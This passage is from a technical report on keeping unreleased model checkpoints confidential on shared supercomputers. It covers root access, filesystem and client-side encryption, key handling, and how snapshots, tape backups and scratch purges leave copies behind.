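On a compute node, root can read the memory of every running program. If the node is part of a training run, that includes the part of the model its GPUs are working on, and no filesystem setting prevents it. A login node is more useful to an intruder because many people use it at once and may have Kerberos tickets or other credentials there. The most dangerous Lustre client is one with both `admin` and `trusted` switched on, because root on that machine can read the entire filesystem. The Lustre manual suggests this combination for backup and data-transfer nodes, which need to handle everyone's files. Data-transfer nodes also exchange files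 with the outside world, so they are among the machines a centre most needs to keep up to date.

Prout and colleagues call a wave of breaches at European computing centres in May 2020 the most egregious so far. Centres in Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and possibly Spain took machines offline to clean up, which interrupted research, including work on COVID-19. Prout and colleagues concentrate on the lost computing time and don't discuss how the intruders got in, whether they became root, or whether they copied any data. The case shows that attackers do target academic supercomputers and can break into several at around the same time, but it isn't evidence that they take research files, let alone model weights.

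After a breach, the centre can remove the intruder's programs, change passwords and reinstall the nodes, but it can't take back copied checkpoints. If its logs don't show which files the intruder opened, a team with checkpoints on the machine may have to assume that the weights were copied. Prout and colleagues add that a breach can leave people unable to trust their data and computations. For a training team, this includes the possibility that someone has changed a checkpoint.

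Some of Lincoln Laboratory's measures slow intruders down before they gain root access. Users can log in to a compute node only while they have a job running there, so a stolen account doesn't give access to the whole machine. Hiding users' programs from one another also protected the laboratory against a vulnerability in Slurm, a widely used job scheduler, before anyone had announced it. That vulnerability leaked information, which is less serious than a flaw that gives an intruder root access.

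In Lustre 2.17, an administrator who has found an intruder can respond faster by banning the client's network identifier. The servers then refuse the client's requests, even if it has already mounted the filesystem. Vef and Buisson recommend this where staff can't shut the machine down. Disabling a nodemap only blocks new mounts, so existing ones keep working.

### How long known flaws stay open

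Privilege escalation often depends on a flaw for which the developers have released a fix that the centre hasn't installed. Supercomputing centres have reason to delay because fixes can slow their machines. According to Prout and colleagues, the fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that could leak data between programs, reduced performance by 15 to 40%. Some industries refused to accept that loss, and operating systems now include options to turn the protection off. On a run as large as that of Apertus, even a small slowdown would be expensive.

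A bug fix can take years to reach a supercomputer. During training for the Apertus project, nodes on Alps kept crashing because of a race condition in the Linux kernel, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. Ordinary use of the GPU driver could trigger it. Developers had reported and patched the bug in 2022, but Coles and colleagues found that the newest kernel validated for Alps when Apertus was training in 2025 still had it.

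They report the bug as a cause of crashes, and nothing in their account suggests that anyone could have used it to become root. But a security fix reaches the machine in the same way. Kernel developers publish it, the suppliers of the machine's software include it in a new version, and the centre tests that version before installing it. If a fix for a frequent crash took more than two years to arrive, a fix for a security hole that nobody had noticed on that machine could take as long.

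It's understandable that the centre didn't install a newer kernel. A new kernel would have to work with the GPU driver, the network and the Lustre client, and a mistake could stop every job on the machine. Coles and colleagues list nine layers of software and hardware between the Apertus program and the storage, and mismatched versions of two of them made communication between nodes unstable and restarts from checkpoints unreliable.

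The engineers found it quicker to add their own version of the corrected function to NVIDIA's driver, which they could send out to the nodes without replacing the kernel. A centre could fix some urgent security flaws in a similar way, and it would probably act faster on a flaw that gave every user root than on one that caused a crash. One example from one machine can't show how fast centres usually patch.

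Training runs are also easier to interrupt for repairs than their length suggests. The Apertus run was a chain of jobs of at most 48 hours each, so a centre could update and restart a group of nodes between jobs, and no node would have to wait more than two days for an update.

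## Whether encryption can keep administrators out

A team that doesn't want to depend on quick patches or on the centre's staff can encrypt its checkpoints. Encryption scrambles data with a key, a short secret number, so someone who copies the scrambled file without the key can't run the model. The checkpoint is therefore only as secure as the key. A checkpoint being saved passes through the training program, the filesystem client on the compute node, a storage server and a drive, and any of these can encrypt it.

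| What encrypts the checkpoint | Where the key is during a run | Where the weights are unencrypted | Whom this keeps out |
|---|---|---|---|
| the drives | in the drives, once a storage server has unlocked them | storage servers, network, compute nodes | a thief with a disk |
| the storage servers | in the servers' memory | storage servers, network, compute nodes | a thief with a disk |
| the Lustre client | in the memory of nodes where somebody has unlocked the directory | those nodes | a thief, storage administrators, and users and root on all other nodes |
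| the GPFS client | on a key server and in the memory of every authorised node | those nodes | a thief, and storage administrators who control neither those nodes nor the key server |
| the training program | in the job's memory | the job's memory | a thief, storage administrators and other users |

Root on a node that is running the job can get past all five.

### Drives and storage servers

A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything with a key stored inside the drive, and it locks when it loses power. The storage system must present a second key to unlock it. *IBM Storage Scale* (Gerrard, Bolinches and colleagues, 2024) describes IBM's version, in which a separate key server holds the second key and the storage software fetches it at start-up. Someone who pulls a drive out of the rack can't read it, and the centre can erase a drive at once by changing the key inside. The encryption has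 almost no measurable effect on speed.

But while the system is running, the drives are unlocked and the storage server sends data out in readable form. A storage administrator can still open Anna's checkpoint, and so can an intruder on another node who impersonates Anna.

A storage server can also encrypt data before writing it to ordinary disks. The key is then kept in the server rather than the drive, but the result is much the same. IBM says that this option on one of its storage systems protects data on "discarded, lost, or stolen storage devices". This is useful on a big machine. If 1% of Capstor's 8,480 hard disks fail each year (an assumed rate), about 85 leave the building annually, some containing pieces of checkpoints.

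### Encryption by the Lustre client

Lustre has been able to encrypt file contents on the client since version 2.14 and file names since 2.15. It uses fscrypt, a part of Linux that encrypts chosen directories. After a user sets a key for a directory, the compute node encrypts everything they write there before sending it, so the storage servers only handle encrypted data. *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2022) describes the server side as "almost not aware of encryption".

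The University of Tübingen gives users commands to encrypt, unlock and lock their own directories on its Lustre filesystem. A directory must be empty when encryption is set up, so encryption is easiest to set up before a training run starts. A team that does it later has to copy its existing checkpoints into a new encrypted directory and delete the originals.

This makes up for several weaknesses of ordinary permissions. If a student makes the directory readable by everyone, Clara can find the files from her own node but can't decrypt them. An intruder with root on an unrelated node can still act as Anna, but can't decrypt the files either. On a node where Anna has unlocked the directory, however, fscrypt leaves access control to the usual permission bits. If she unlocks it on a login node that Clara is also using, and the checkpoint has permissions 644, Clara may be able to read it.

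According to the Linux documentation *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, file sizes, permissions and timestamps remain visible without the key, so an outsider may still be able to estimate the model's size. The documentation also doesn't guarantee protection if somebody alters the stored files before their owner next opens them. A storage administrator who can't read a checkpoint could therefore still damage it. Buisson notes that changing one byte makes decryption return garbage.

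Backups can also mean that more people have the key. As of Buisson's 2022 presentation, fscrypt prevented programs without the key from reading even the encrypted contents, so whoever ran the backups needed the key too. He proposed a way around this, arguing that the encrypted data is useless without the key.

### Encryption by the GPFS client

GPFS uses two layers of keys. Each file has its own key, which encrypts the contents:

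$$\text{stored contents} = E_{\text{file key}}(\text{contents}), \qquad \text{stored key} = E_{\text{master key}}(\text{file key}).$$

GPFS stores each file's key in encrypted form in the file's metadata, and the master key comes from a key server outside the cluster. To open a file, a compute node identifies itself to the key server with a certificate, receives the master key, uses it to recover the file's key and decrypts the contents. A centre can also require several master keys for one file. When a program creates a file, GPFS uses rules to determine whether to encrypt it, so encryption doesn't depend on users remembering to turn it on. GPFS leaves file names readable.

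Gerrard and colleagues recommend having different staff run the key server, so that an administrator with full rights over the cluster can't change which keys exist or who may use them. They call this the four-eyes principle. Root on any authorised node can still use a master key that the node has fetched, because the certificate belongs to the node rather than to a user, and the key stays in the memory of the node's GPFS software.

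GPFS encryption therefore works well for separating clusters, but poorly for separating people who share one. If Anna's and Clara's jobs run on the same nodes, they rely on the same certificate, and only permissions keep Clara out of the checkpoints. For encryption to keep her out, a training team would need its own nodes, with a certificate that the rest of the machine doesn't have.

GPFS can also leave unencrypted data in places a team might not think of. Sawdon (2016), in *Encryption*, a reply on the GPFS users' mailing list, says that data is in clear text in the node's buffer pool, the memory where GPFS keeps recently read and written data. A centre can also let a node copy recently read data to a local solid-state drive. IBM's *Encryption and a local read-only cache (LROC) device* warns customers who allow this for encrypted files that they must protect the clear text on that drive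 themselves. Otherwise parts of a checkpoint could remain there in clear text after a job has read it back.

Client-side encryption protects data from eavesdropping on the network because it encrypts the data before it leaves the node, whereas data stored on encrypted drives crosses the network in readable form. Gerrard and colleagues show this in their comparison, which contradicts their earlier suggestion that people worried about eavesdropping use server-side encryption.

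### Encryption by the training program

The training program can encrypt a checkpoint before the filesystem receives it. This works on any filesystem, and the team doesn't have to wait for the centre to enable anything. A programmer can give PyTorch's basic saving function a file object that encrypts data before writing it. The method also suits large runs, because each process writes a separate file and doesn't have to coordinate with the others. The team has to write and maintain the extra code, and it can't read its checkpoints if it loses the key.

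A job could also use a pair of keys, a public one that only encrypts and a private one that decrypts. Jobs normally read back only the newest checkpoint, so a job could encrypt older ones with the public key while the private key stayed on a computer at the university. An intruder who broke into a node late in the run would then find the current weights but couldn't open the earlier checkpoints. The benefit is limited because the current weights are usually the ones most worth stealing.

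### The key and the running job

A job must decrypt model weights before it can compute with them. Root can read any program's memory, so root on a node running the job can copy the decrypted weights or the key, no matter which layer of the system handles encryption. Preventing this would require processors and GPUs that encrypt the job's memory so that even the operating system cannot read it, and a key server that releases the key only after the hardware proves that the right software is running.

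The claim in NIST's guide that separate keys could keep out even an administrator therefore holds only for someone who runs the storage but not the compute nodes. At many centres, the same person may run both.

Batch jobs make it harder still. Anna can type a passphrase at a login node, but a job in a chain like that of Apertus may start at three in the morning and has to fetch the key without her. The easy solution is to save the key in a file in her home directory, but a storage administrator or an intruder acting as Anna could find it there and decrypt the checkpoints.

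### A workflow that distrusts the centre's own root

Nolte, Spicher and colleagues (2023), in *Secure HPC*, describe a solution that they built at GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, mainly for medical data. They assume that an attacker already has root on some login or compute node, and that the centre's own administrators aren't completely trustworthy either. A job runs as follows:

1. On their own computer, users encrypt their data, their software and the job's script, and sign the script.
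2. They upload the encrypted files to the shared filesystem and send the keys separately to a key server.
3. The scheduler starts the job on a specially secured node, which checks the signature and decrypts the script.
4. The script contains a token that works only once. The node exchanges it for the keys, decrypts the data and runs the software.
5. The job can save its results only in an encrypted container, and the node deletes the keys at the end.

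The signature stops someone with root elsewhere from submitting a job in Anna's name. If a thief uses the token first, the real job fails, which reveals the theft. The key server also sends keys only to the addresses of secured nodes. Nobody can log in to these nodes, and the network hardware blocks traffic to them from ordinary nodes. Nolte and colleagues leave encrypted memory for future work, so protecting the weights while the job runs depends on keeping root off the node.

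The GWDG (2023) workflow shuts out most administrators but leaves a few whom users still have to trust, so telling users that "even legitimate admins would not get access to the data" is slightly too strong. The design's security depends on the image server, which supplies the operating system that each node starts from. Someone who controlled this server could distribute a version that copied the keys. GWDG keeps it behind a second layer of security, and the other administrators' machines can't log in to it.

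Simpler versions require researchers to trust more people. Philipps-University Marburg's *Workshop* teaches researchers to encrypt data on their own computers and decrypt it only in the memory of a node that no other user shares. This protects the stored files, but an administrator with root access to that node can read the memory. Syed, Kupcevic and colleagues at Harvard also treat storage as untrusted and encrypt data on the client, so that they don't have to build a separate storage system for every sensitive dataset.

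GWDG can turn ordinary nodes into secured ones by restarting them with different software, so a training team wouldn't need new hardware. But the basic version of this setup keeps data in encrypted containers that only one node at a time can write to. For jobs on many nodes, Nolte and colleagues prefer to have the program encrypt its own files with a key from the key server, and a training program could do much the same.

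The lack of logins and normal monitoring might be the bigger obstacle. On secured nodes, the Apertus engineers would have had to diagnose their crashes and slowdowns using only the logs the job could save in encrypted form.

### What it costs in speed

Writing a BLOOM checkpoint to Lustre with encrypted traffic would take about an hour only if a single node wrote the whole checkpoint. This estimate uses HPCwire's figure of 500 to 700 MB per second, which comes from a test in *Lustre & Kerberos* (Buisson, 2015) that used one client with 12 processor cores and one data server. It therefore gives only limited support to the common objection that encryption is too slow for supercomputers.

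BLOOM trained on 48 nodes. If each of them wrote at the lower of the two speeds, the checkpoint would take

$$\frac{2{,}300\ \text{GB}}{48 \times 0.5\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 96\ \text{seconds},$$

or 68 seconds at the higher one, provided the storage servers could keep up. Without encryption it took 40. BLOOM saved every three hours, so even if training had stopped completely during each save, encrypted traffic at the slower rate would have taken up less than 1% of the time.

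The servers have to decrypt this traffic, which could limit how fast checkpoints are saved. If each of Capstor's 80 data servers could handle only 0.5 GB per second, as in the 2015 test, saving a 1.26 TB Apertus checkpoint would take about 32 seconds, however many nodes were writing. The run saved a checkpoint about every 24 minutes, so saving would take up only about 2% of the time, and training continued during saves.

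Encrypting traffic still slowed Lustre substantially in later tests. Mark reported in *SSK configuration*, a message to the Lustre mailing list, that encrypting traffic with shared keys reduced write speed by 53% and read speed by 81% in a test on Amazon's cloud. Diprose (2022) told British Lustre users that "performance sucks" with full Kerberos encryption, and that Kerberos doesn't encrypt the data on the disks. He favoured encrypting data on the client and using Kerberos only to check identities.

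NVIDIA also uses Kerberos only to check identities. *Cross-Realm Lustre Kerberos on Large GPU clusters* (Degremont, 2023) reports that the other Kerberos modes slow the filesystem too much, while checking identities did not slow large reads and writes. *AI Workload Optimization with Lustre* (Dauchy and Degremont, 2024) describes training language models on storage with Kerberos switched on and a peak speed of about 1 TB per second. It reports that storage speed did not limit the runs.

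Encryption on the client slows reads and writes much less. Early versions of Lustre's feature reduced the speed of long writes by 30 to 35%, but by version 2.15.2 Buisson, who worked for Lustre's developer Whamcloud, reported a loss of only 5 to 10% on large writes and less than 10% on reads. At a loss of 10%, BLOOM's 40-second save would take about 44 seconds. Buisson again tested a single client, but each client encrypts its own data without using the servers, so the slowdown should grow little as a run adds nodes.

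In a Göttingen test of long writes from one node, encryption reduced the speed from 2.8 to 0.6 GiB per second. It had much less effect on a real task, classifying stages of sleep from patients' recordings, where the median job took 220 seconds instead of 213.5. The abstract of *Secure HPC* gives this second result as 97% of normal performance, but each job read at most a few hundred megabytes and spent most of its time computing, so slow storage could hardly affect it.

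Nolte and colleagues also tested GoCryptFS, which encrypts files on top of an existing filesystem, on 80 nodes at once. The nodes wrote 6.0 GiB per second with it and 9.2 without it. At those speeds, a BLOOM checkpoint would take about six minutes to save instead of four. The extra two minutes would be bearable for a run that saves every three hours, but could be a nuisance for one that saves every 24 minutes, unless training continued during the save.

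Sawdon adds that GPFS users notice encryption when a program has to wait for random reads and writes. Training programs read their text in small pieces, so encrypting the training data could slow training more than encrypting checkpoints would. Lustre's client encryption applies to chosen directories, so a team can encrypt the checkpoints and leave the text unencrypted. Speed is therefore a weak objection to encrypting checkpoints, and it is harder to get the key to only the right nodes.

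### Encrypted storage on Alps

CSCS now lists one storage system on Alps, Ritom, with the "encryption and multi-tenancy required for secure computing". Multi-tenancy means keeping organisations that share the storage apart. Ritom provides scratch space on solid-state drives. CSCS mentions neither feature for Capstor, where the Apertus checkpoints almost certainly went.

Ritom would be fast enough, since writing an Apertus checkpoint at its listed speed of 317 GB per second would take about four seconds. All 4,400 checkpoints would fill about three quarters of its 7.2 petabytes of real capacity, so a team would have to delete or move most of them.

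CSCS doesn't specify where Ritom's encryption keys are kept or who can use them. If the storage system holds them, encryption protects a checkpoint from someone who steals a drive, but the centre's storage administrators can still read it. If each tenant can keep its keys on a server that CSCS doesn't run, and withdraw them, it could at least prevent the centre's staff from reading its stored files when it isn't using them. A team that needs to keep its weights private should ask CSCS how the keys are managed before saving its first checkpoint.

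## What snapshots, tape backups and scratch purges leave behind

Most checkpoints of a long run are useful for a few hours, and the team deletes them soon afterwards. By then the centre's software may have copied them, and the team doesn't control how long it keeps the copies. Other software deletes scratch files that nobody has used for a while. How long an unreleased model stays readable depends on both the copying and the deletion.

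### One checkpoint on Alps

Suppose Anna's project uses Alps, and on 1 March her job saves a checkpoint to her scratch directory on Capstor, which only she can enter. On 5 March she copies it to Store, the project space, so that Ben can test it. By 20 March the team has a better model, so she deletes the copy in Store but forgets the one on scratch, and nobody opens that one again. The periods that CSCS documents give this timeline:

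| Date | What happens | Copies that exist | Who can read them, apart from root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | the job saves the checkpoint | scratch | Anna |
| 5 March | Anna copies it to Store | scratch, Store | Anna and the project group |
| 6 March | the daily backup runs | scratch, Store, tape | Anna, the project group and the backup staff |
| 20 March | Anna deletes the copy in Store | scratch, tape | Anna and the backup staff |
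| about 4 April | the purge deletes the scratch copy | tape | the backup staff, and anyone for whom they restore it |

The purge on Capstor removes files that nobody has read or written for 30 days. Copying the checkpoint on 5 March counted as reading it, so the 30 days started again. The limit on Iopsstor, the solid-state scratch system, is 14 days. If Anna had used Iopsstor, the purge would have deleted the scratch copy around 19 March, a day before she deleted the other copy.

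The table has no end date for the tape copy because CSCS doesn't say how long it keeps copies of files that users have deleted. It keeps the three most recent copies of every file, but that limit applies to each file separately. Training programs usually give each checkpoint a new name, so if the team moved 50 checkpoints to Store, all 50 would go to tape.

If Anna had deleted the Store copy the afternoon she made it, before the backup ran, there would presumably be no tape copy. CSCS doesn't clean Store automatically, so the copy would have stayed there until three months after the project ended if she had never deleted it.

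To get a file back, a user sends the service desk its full path and a date. (CSCS's example paths are on scratch, although the same guide states that scratch has no backups. The example is probably just careless, but a team that is counting on there being no backups should ask.)

### Snapshots keep old permissions

CSCS takes snapshots only of home directories, so Anna's checkpoint never appears in one. Other centres snapshot the filesystems where checkpoints are stored. Queen Mary University of London takes a snapshot of all its GPFS storage, including scratch, every night and keeps each one for a week, according to its guide *Backups and snapshots*.

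A snapshot initially needs little space because the filesystem doesn't copy the files. On GPFS, it contains pointers to the data blocks that made up each file when the snapshot was taken (IBM, 2024). If somebody later changes or deletes a file, the old blocks stay on disk for as long as a snapshot points to them.

Users at QMUL can recover a deleted file themselves by finding the right date in a directory called `.snapshots` and copying the file out. The snapshot has to include each file's permissions as well as its contents, or everyone could read everyone else's old files. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Updated data protection* (2023) lists permissions among the things a snapshot captures.

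But a snapshot keeps the permissions that files had when it was taken. Suppose that on Monday Anna makes a checkpoint and its directory readable by everyone, and the centre takes a snapshot that night. On Tuesday she notices the mistake and closes both. Clara can no longer open the live file, but she can still read the copy in the snapshot until the centre deletes it a week later. Anna can't correct the copy's permissions because, according to IBM's *mmcrsnapshot command*, users can change files and their attributes only in the active filesystem.

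Several other sources also indicate that snapshots keep the original files' permissions. QMUL states that files in its snapshots have "exactly the same permissions" as the originals. AI4D-IASC's *GPFS snapshots*, a guide to the Trixie cluster, tells users that they can recover any data they had access to in its original location. Hitachi Vantara, which makes other storage systems, describes access privileges as preserved intact in *Accessing snapshots through NFS exports and SMB shares*. In *Permissions on snapshots (previous versions)*, a thread on the user forum of NetApp, another storage maker, bobby_gillette asked whether snapshots had to have the same permissions as the live data. Other users replied that snapshots keep the permissions from the time they were taken.

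UTHPC's *Backups and snapshots on the Cluster filesystems*, from the University of Tartu in Estonia, is less clear. It describes snapshots as having the same access privileges as the main fileset, which could mean either the old permissions or the current ones. None of these sources reports a test in which somebody restricted a file's permissions and then tried to open the older snapshot copy. A team can run that test overnight at its own centre with a harmless file.

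Closing the top directory protects everything below it on the live filesystem, but it may not protect the snapshots. By default, GPFS puts them in a directory at the root of the filesystem, according to IBM's *mmsnapdir command*. A path from there goes through the frozen copies of Anna's directories, with their old permissions, instead of the live ones. Administrators can also make snapshots available inside every directory. Closing Anna's live directory blocks that route but leaves the one from the root open.

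Hiding snapshots from users would help, but the options vary by storage system. On NetApp's systems, everyone who can read a storage volume over NFS can enter its snapshot directory by default, and NetApp's *How to control access to the snapshot directory for NFS clients* warns that administrators can't tighten the permissions on that directory. They can hide it from users, according to a forum reply. In IBM Ideas Portal's *more control over hiding snapshot dirs / extend mmsnapdir* (2022), a GPFS customer asked IBM for a way to hide the snapshot directories of individual filesets because they got in the way of copying data between systems. IBM listed the request under "Future consideration".

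Removing someone from a group should also end their access to old copies. A snapshot preserves each file's group ID, but the system checks that ID against the user's current groups. If Ben leaves `lm70` and logs in again, he loses access to the checkpoints in the snapshots as well as the live ones. But if a file was open to everyone when the snapshot was taken, removing him from the group doesn't block his access to that copy. The administrators would have to delete the whole snapshot, and other users could no longer recover files from that night.

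Snapshots can also multiply the number of checkpoints. Suppose a run keeps only its three newest ones and replaces all three within a day. After a week of nightly snapshots, up to

$$7 \times 3 = 21$$

checkpoints that the team has deleted are still readable by whoever could read them before. At 1.26 TB each, roughly the size of a full Apertus checkpoint, they take up about 26 TB. Space may be why some centres take fewer snapshots of large directories. The US National Institutes of Health normally keep two nightly and one weekly snapshot of users' data directories, but NIH's *File Backups and Snapshots on the HPC Systems* notes that very large ones may have only a single nightly snapshot.

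Home directories are too small for checkpoints, but their snapshots often last longer. At the French centre run by CEA, backups of home directories stay in a directory called `~/.snapshot` for six months. Each user has only 5 GB in their home directory, but a file with an encryption key fits easily. If Anna saves a key there so her jobs can run overnight and later deletes the file, the key may remain in the snapshot directory for months. Clara still can't read it if the original file was private, but an intruder who takes over Anna's account can. To be safe, Anna would have to encrypt the checkpoints again with a new key and delete the old versions.

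### What goes to tape

A backup program scans the directory tree daily or weekly, compares it with its records and copies new or changed files to tape. It has to read every user's files, whatever their permissions, so it normally runs as root on a machine that the storage servers give unrestricted access. On GPFS it can read from a snapshot, which stays consistent while users keep writing. QMUL says it makes extra snapshots for this purpose.

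Ordinary users can't read the tapes. At QMUL and CSCS they ask staff to restore a file, and the staff have to decide whether the person asking is entitled to it. That is a stronger barrier than permission bits if the staff do check. A former project member might know a checkpoint's exact path and date and have a plausible reason for wanting it.

Backup programs generally save a file's owner, group and permissions with its contents, and restore them together. If the staff restore a checkpoint from a backup made before Anna corrected its permissions, the wrong permissions may come back. Neither QMUL nor CSCS describes how it handles this. The team can ask the staff to restore the files into a directory that other users already can't open, then check the permissions before moving the files.

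How long a deleted file stays on tape varies by centre:

- QMUL, which uses IBM's Storage Protect software, keeps its nightly backups for three months.
- UTHPC keeps the last copy of a deleted file for 60 days after the backup program has noticed the deletion. The program runs weekly, so a file that somebody deletes just after one run can stay on tape for about 67 days.
- The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs the country's national clusters, keeps copies of home and project files for 30 days, and deleted files for 60 days more.
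- At the Swedish centre UPPMAX, home files stay on tape for up to 90 days after their owner deletes them, according to UPPMAX's *Disk storage guide*.

If CSCS followed Tartu's rule, the tape copy of Anna's checkpoint would expire around 20 May, two months after she deleted the file from Store and more than six weeks after the last disk copy was gone.

Large checkpoints aren't always backed up to tape, because tape costs money. IGBMC, a French biology institute, backs up project spaces only if they are smaller than 10 TB. Five full BLOOM checkpoints would put a project over that limit, and backups of the whole project would stop. NIH doesn't back up data directories, and CEA doesn't back up its work space. UPPMAX backs up home directories but lets users exclude files by putting them in a folder called `nobackup`. If a team can tolerate losing a checkpoint, space without backups is an advantage,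 because deleting the file leaves no copy on tape.

Tapes also leave the machine room. QMUL keeps its cartridges at a different site from the cluster, and every four weeks NIH sends a full copy of its users' home directories off-site for eight weeks. This protects the data from a fire, but someone could take it from the second site, in transit, or from a contractor if one is used. Modern tape drives can encrypt what they write, which makes a lost cartridge useless without the key. The backup guides from QMUL and CSCS don't mention whether either centre does this.

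A checkpoint that the training program encrypted stays encrypted on tape. Encryption by the Lustre client is less certain to protect the tape copy, because a backup program with the key could write the files unencrypted.

A tape archive holds the file itself, whereas a backup is a spare copy. Purdue University's tape archive, Fortress, runs HPSS, a system designed for very large collections. Like the archive at CINES, CEA's archive, also called STORE, moves files to tape automatically, usually based on when they were last modified. A file in CEA's archive keeps its place in the directory tree when its contents move to tape, so its permissions still control who can open it. A checkpoint there can stay readable to the project group for years, while a backup copy is accessible only through the staff and eventually expires.

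### The files that Kyoto lost

Backup software needs such broad access that a mistake in it can affect many unrelated projects. In December 2021, a faulty backup program at Kyoto University deleted researchers' files from the `/LARGE0` filesystem over almost two days. According to the university's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021), the program removed about 34 million files, or 77 TB, belonging to 14 groups. The university couldn't restore the files of four of those groups from backup.

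Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied the storage and had changed the program in an update. Tom's Hardware's *77TB of Research Data Lost Because of HPE Software Update* explains that a script should have deleted only log files more than ten days old. The Stack reported that HPE accepted "100% responsibility" in a letter to the university.

The lost files were probably not backups, or at least not all of them were, although both news reports describe them that way. The university's notice lists files in `/LARGE0` and identifies which groups' files the university could restore from backup and which it couldn't, so most of the groups still had backups after the deletion.

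Nothing in the three accounts of the Kyoto deletion suggests that anyone read data they shouldn't have. The incident matters for unreleased weights because a supplier's update changed what a highly privileged program did to 14 groups' files, and it took 43 hours to stop it. People also notice when their files are deleted. If a faulty update had instead copied the files to a directory with looser permissions, the originals would still have been in place, and it might have taken much longer for anyone to complain.

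### How a purge chooses files

Purge programs use timestamps. Linux keeps three for each file: when somebody last read it, when somebody last changed its contents, and when somebody last changed either its contents or a property such as its owner or permissions. According to *Scratch File Purging*, from Purdue's computing centre, RCAC, the university's purge uses the first two, and renaming a file or changing its permissions doesn't protect it. So if Anna has left a checkpoint readable by other users and then restricts its permissions, she doesn't delay its purge from scratch.

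The limits are mostly between two weeks and two months:

| Filesystem | Days without use | Details |
|---|---|---|
| CSCS, Iopsstor | 14 | checks daily |
| Pawsey | 21 | one month until June 2024 |
| CSCS, Capstor | 30 | checks daily |
| Jean Zay | 30 | reading a file is enough to keep it |
| Purdue | 60 on most clusters, 30 on one called Bell | no longer sends warnings |
| CEA | 60 | removes directories that have been empty for more than 30 days |
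| Ohio | 60 | 90 until August 2025; checks weekly |

The 30-day figure for Jean Zay comes from the Jean-Zay documentation, and Silva-Cuevas (2025), a staff member at the centre that runs the machine, gave the same figure in *IDRIS / Jean Zay*. The rules for Pawsey, an Australian centre, are in its *Filesystem Policies*. OSC's *Scratch Filesystem Storage* (2025) records the change at the Ohio Supercomputer Center, which at the same time cut the longest exemption users can request from 90 days to 60.

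Centres purge scratch to save space and keep it fast, not to protect confidentiality. Pawsey gives the example of two projects that each need 500 TB for one big job, which can use the same disks if they run at different times and their old files are deleted in between. CSCS asks users to remove files when its scratch system is 60% full. At 80%, staff start deleting files manually without notice, because performance suffers badly above that level.

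This makes a purge an unreliable way to delete weights. Purdue RCAC warns that files may remain somewhat longer than the limit, but that users should assume they can disappear at any time after it. Someone who wants a file gone therefore has to plan for the latest possible date. In Ohio, where the check is weekly, an unused file could last about 67 days, or roughly two months longer with an exemption.

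Scratch purges don't remove everything. CSCS exempts certain hidden directories that its system creates, and forbids users from storing other data there to avoid the purge. On its Lustre filesystems, the purge deletes files but leaves their directories, so a path containing the model's name, size and training step can remain visible after the weights are gone. CEA eventually removes empty directories but doesn't purge symbolic links, whose target paths can contain the same information.

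### Whether purging protects a checkpoint

A purge limits the harm from some mistakes. If a student leaves a scratch directory open to everyone and nobody uses the checkpoints inside again, Capstor's purge deletes them after about a month. On a filesystem without a purge, they could stay there until the project ended. The centres in the table apply the rule to everyone by default, so it works even for teams that have never thought about security. Purdue and CEA also let users list the files due for deletion, so a careful team can find checkpoints it has forgotten.

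A month is a long time in a training run, though. At one save every 24 minutes, Apertus wrote about 60 checkpoints a day. If the team had relied on a 30-day purge and deleted nothing itself, the number on disk would have reached

$$60 \times 30 = 1{,}800,$$

or nearly 2.3 PB. One user's default quota would have been full within two days, so in practice quotas force teams to delete most checkpoints long before the purge would.

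Reading a file also restarts the purge clock, no matter who reads it or why. A weekly evaluation job can keep a checkpoint on scratch for as long as the project runs, and so can a script that searches every file in a directory for text. If Clara finds an open checkpoint and copies it, the original stays on scratch for another month. The checkpoints that survive the purge are therefore the ones people keep using, which are more likely to be worth stealing.

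Centres forbid users from updating access times artificially to protect files from purges. CSCS scans for users who do this, the Ohio Supercomputer Center may suspend their accounts, and Pawsey complains that the practice overloads the servers that store file names and permissions. These rules don't affect a team that opens a file because it needs it.

(The access time also gives Anna a small clue about intruders. CSCS explains how to display it. If somebody read a checkpoint last night and none of the project's jobs were running, she has a reason to investigate. But the timestamp doesn't record who read the file, and the next read replaces it.)

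The strongest objection to relying on the purge is that it encourages people to make more copies. Purdue RCAC advises users to have their job scripts copy important results to longer-term storage before the job ends, and it no longer warns them before deleting files. A sensible user will therefore copy anything that might matter, and do it early. On Alps, the recommended destination is Store. If Anna copies a checkpoint there from scratch, where only she could read it for 30 days, all her colleagues can read it for a year or more, and another copy goes to tape.

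Quotas also limit how many checkpoints a team can keep in long-term storage. Silva-Cuevas lists 50 TB per project on Jean Zay, enough for 21 of the roughly 850 full checkpoints that the BLOOM run saved. A team will therefore keep the final weights and a few other checkpoints it finds especially interesting. It may also leave out the optimizer state, which a thief wouldn't need either.

So purging helps most with old intermediate checkpoints and hardly at all with the finished model. A team can benefit more from purging by leaving intermediate checkpoints on scratch, where they will expire, and making one encrypted copy of the few it wants to keep.

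### Deleting a file doesn't erase it

When Anna or the purge program deletes a checkpoint, the filesystem removes its name and marks its blocks as free. It normally leaves the contents on the disk until it needs the space. Clara can't read them, because the filesystem doesn't show users the old contents of blocks it reuses for their new files. Somebody with direct access to the disks might recover pieces, although on Lustre these would be scattered over many servers, and the record of how they fit together would be gone or hard to find.

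No one can say how long a deleted file's contents stay on disk. All 4,400 Apertus checkpoints total 5.5 PB, about 4% of Capstor's disk capacity. One project could write for months without overwriting a particular deleted file, but thousands of other users are writing too, and the filesystem reuses free blocks in an order users can't predict. The practical danger is that a disk leaves the building with old data on it, and self-encrypting drives protect against that.

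Overwriting a checkpoint with random data before deleting it often leaves the original data intact. If a snapshot still points to the old blocks, the filesystem keeps them and writes the random data elsewhere. Solid-state drives also usually write changes to fresh memory cells and clear the old ones later. Overwriting the file doesn't change any copies already on tape.

When the retention period for a tape backup ends, the backup program typically deletes its record of where the copy is and treats that stretch of tape as free, but the data stays there until the centre reuses or destroys the cartridge. A restore request through the service desk would then fail, but someone with the cartridge and the right equipment might still be able to read the copy, unless the centre had encrypted it.

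A team that encrypted its checkpoints in the training program can deal with all these remnants much more simply by destroying the key. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable at once, whether it is in a snapshot, on a tape in another building or in blocks that the filesystem hasn't reused yet. But the team has to find every copy of the key first. If Anna once kept it in her home directory at a centre with CEA's rules, the team might have to wait six months for the last snapshot containing it to expire.

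## How easily a checkpoint can be copied out, and what it is worth

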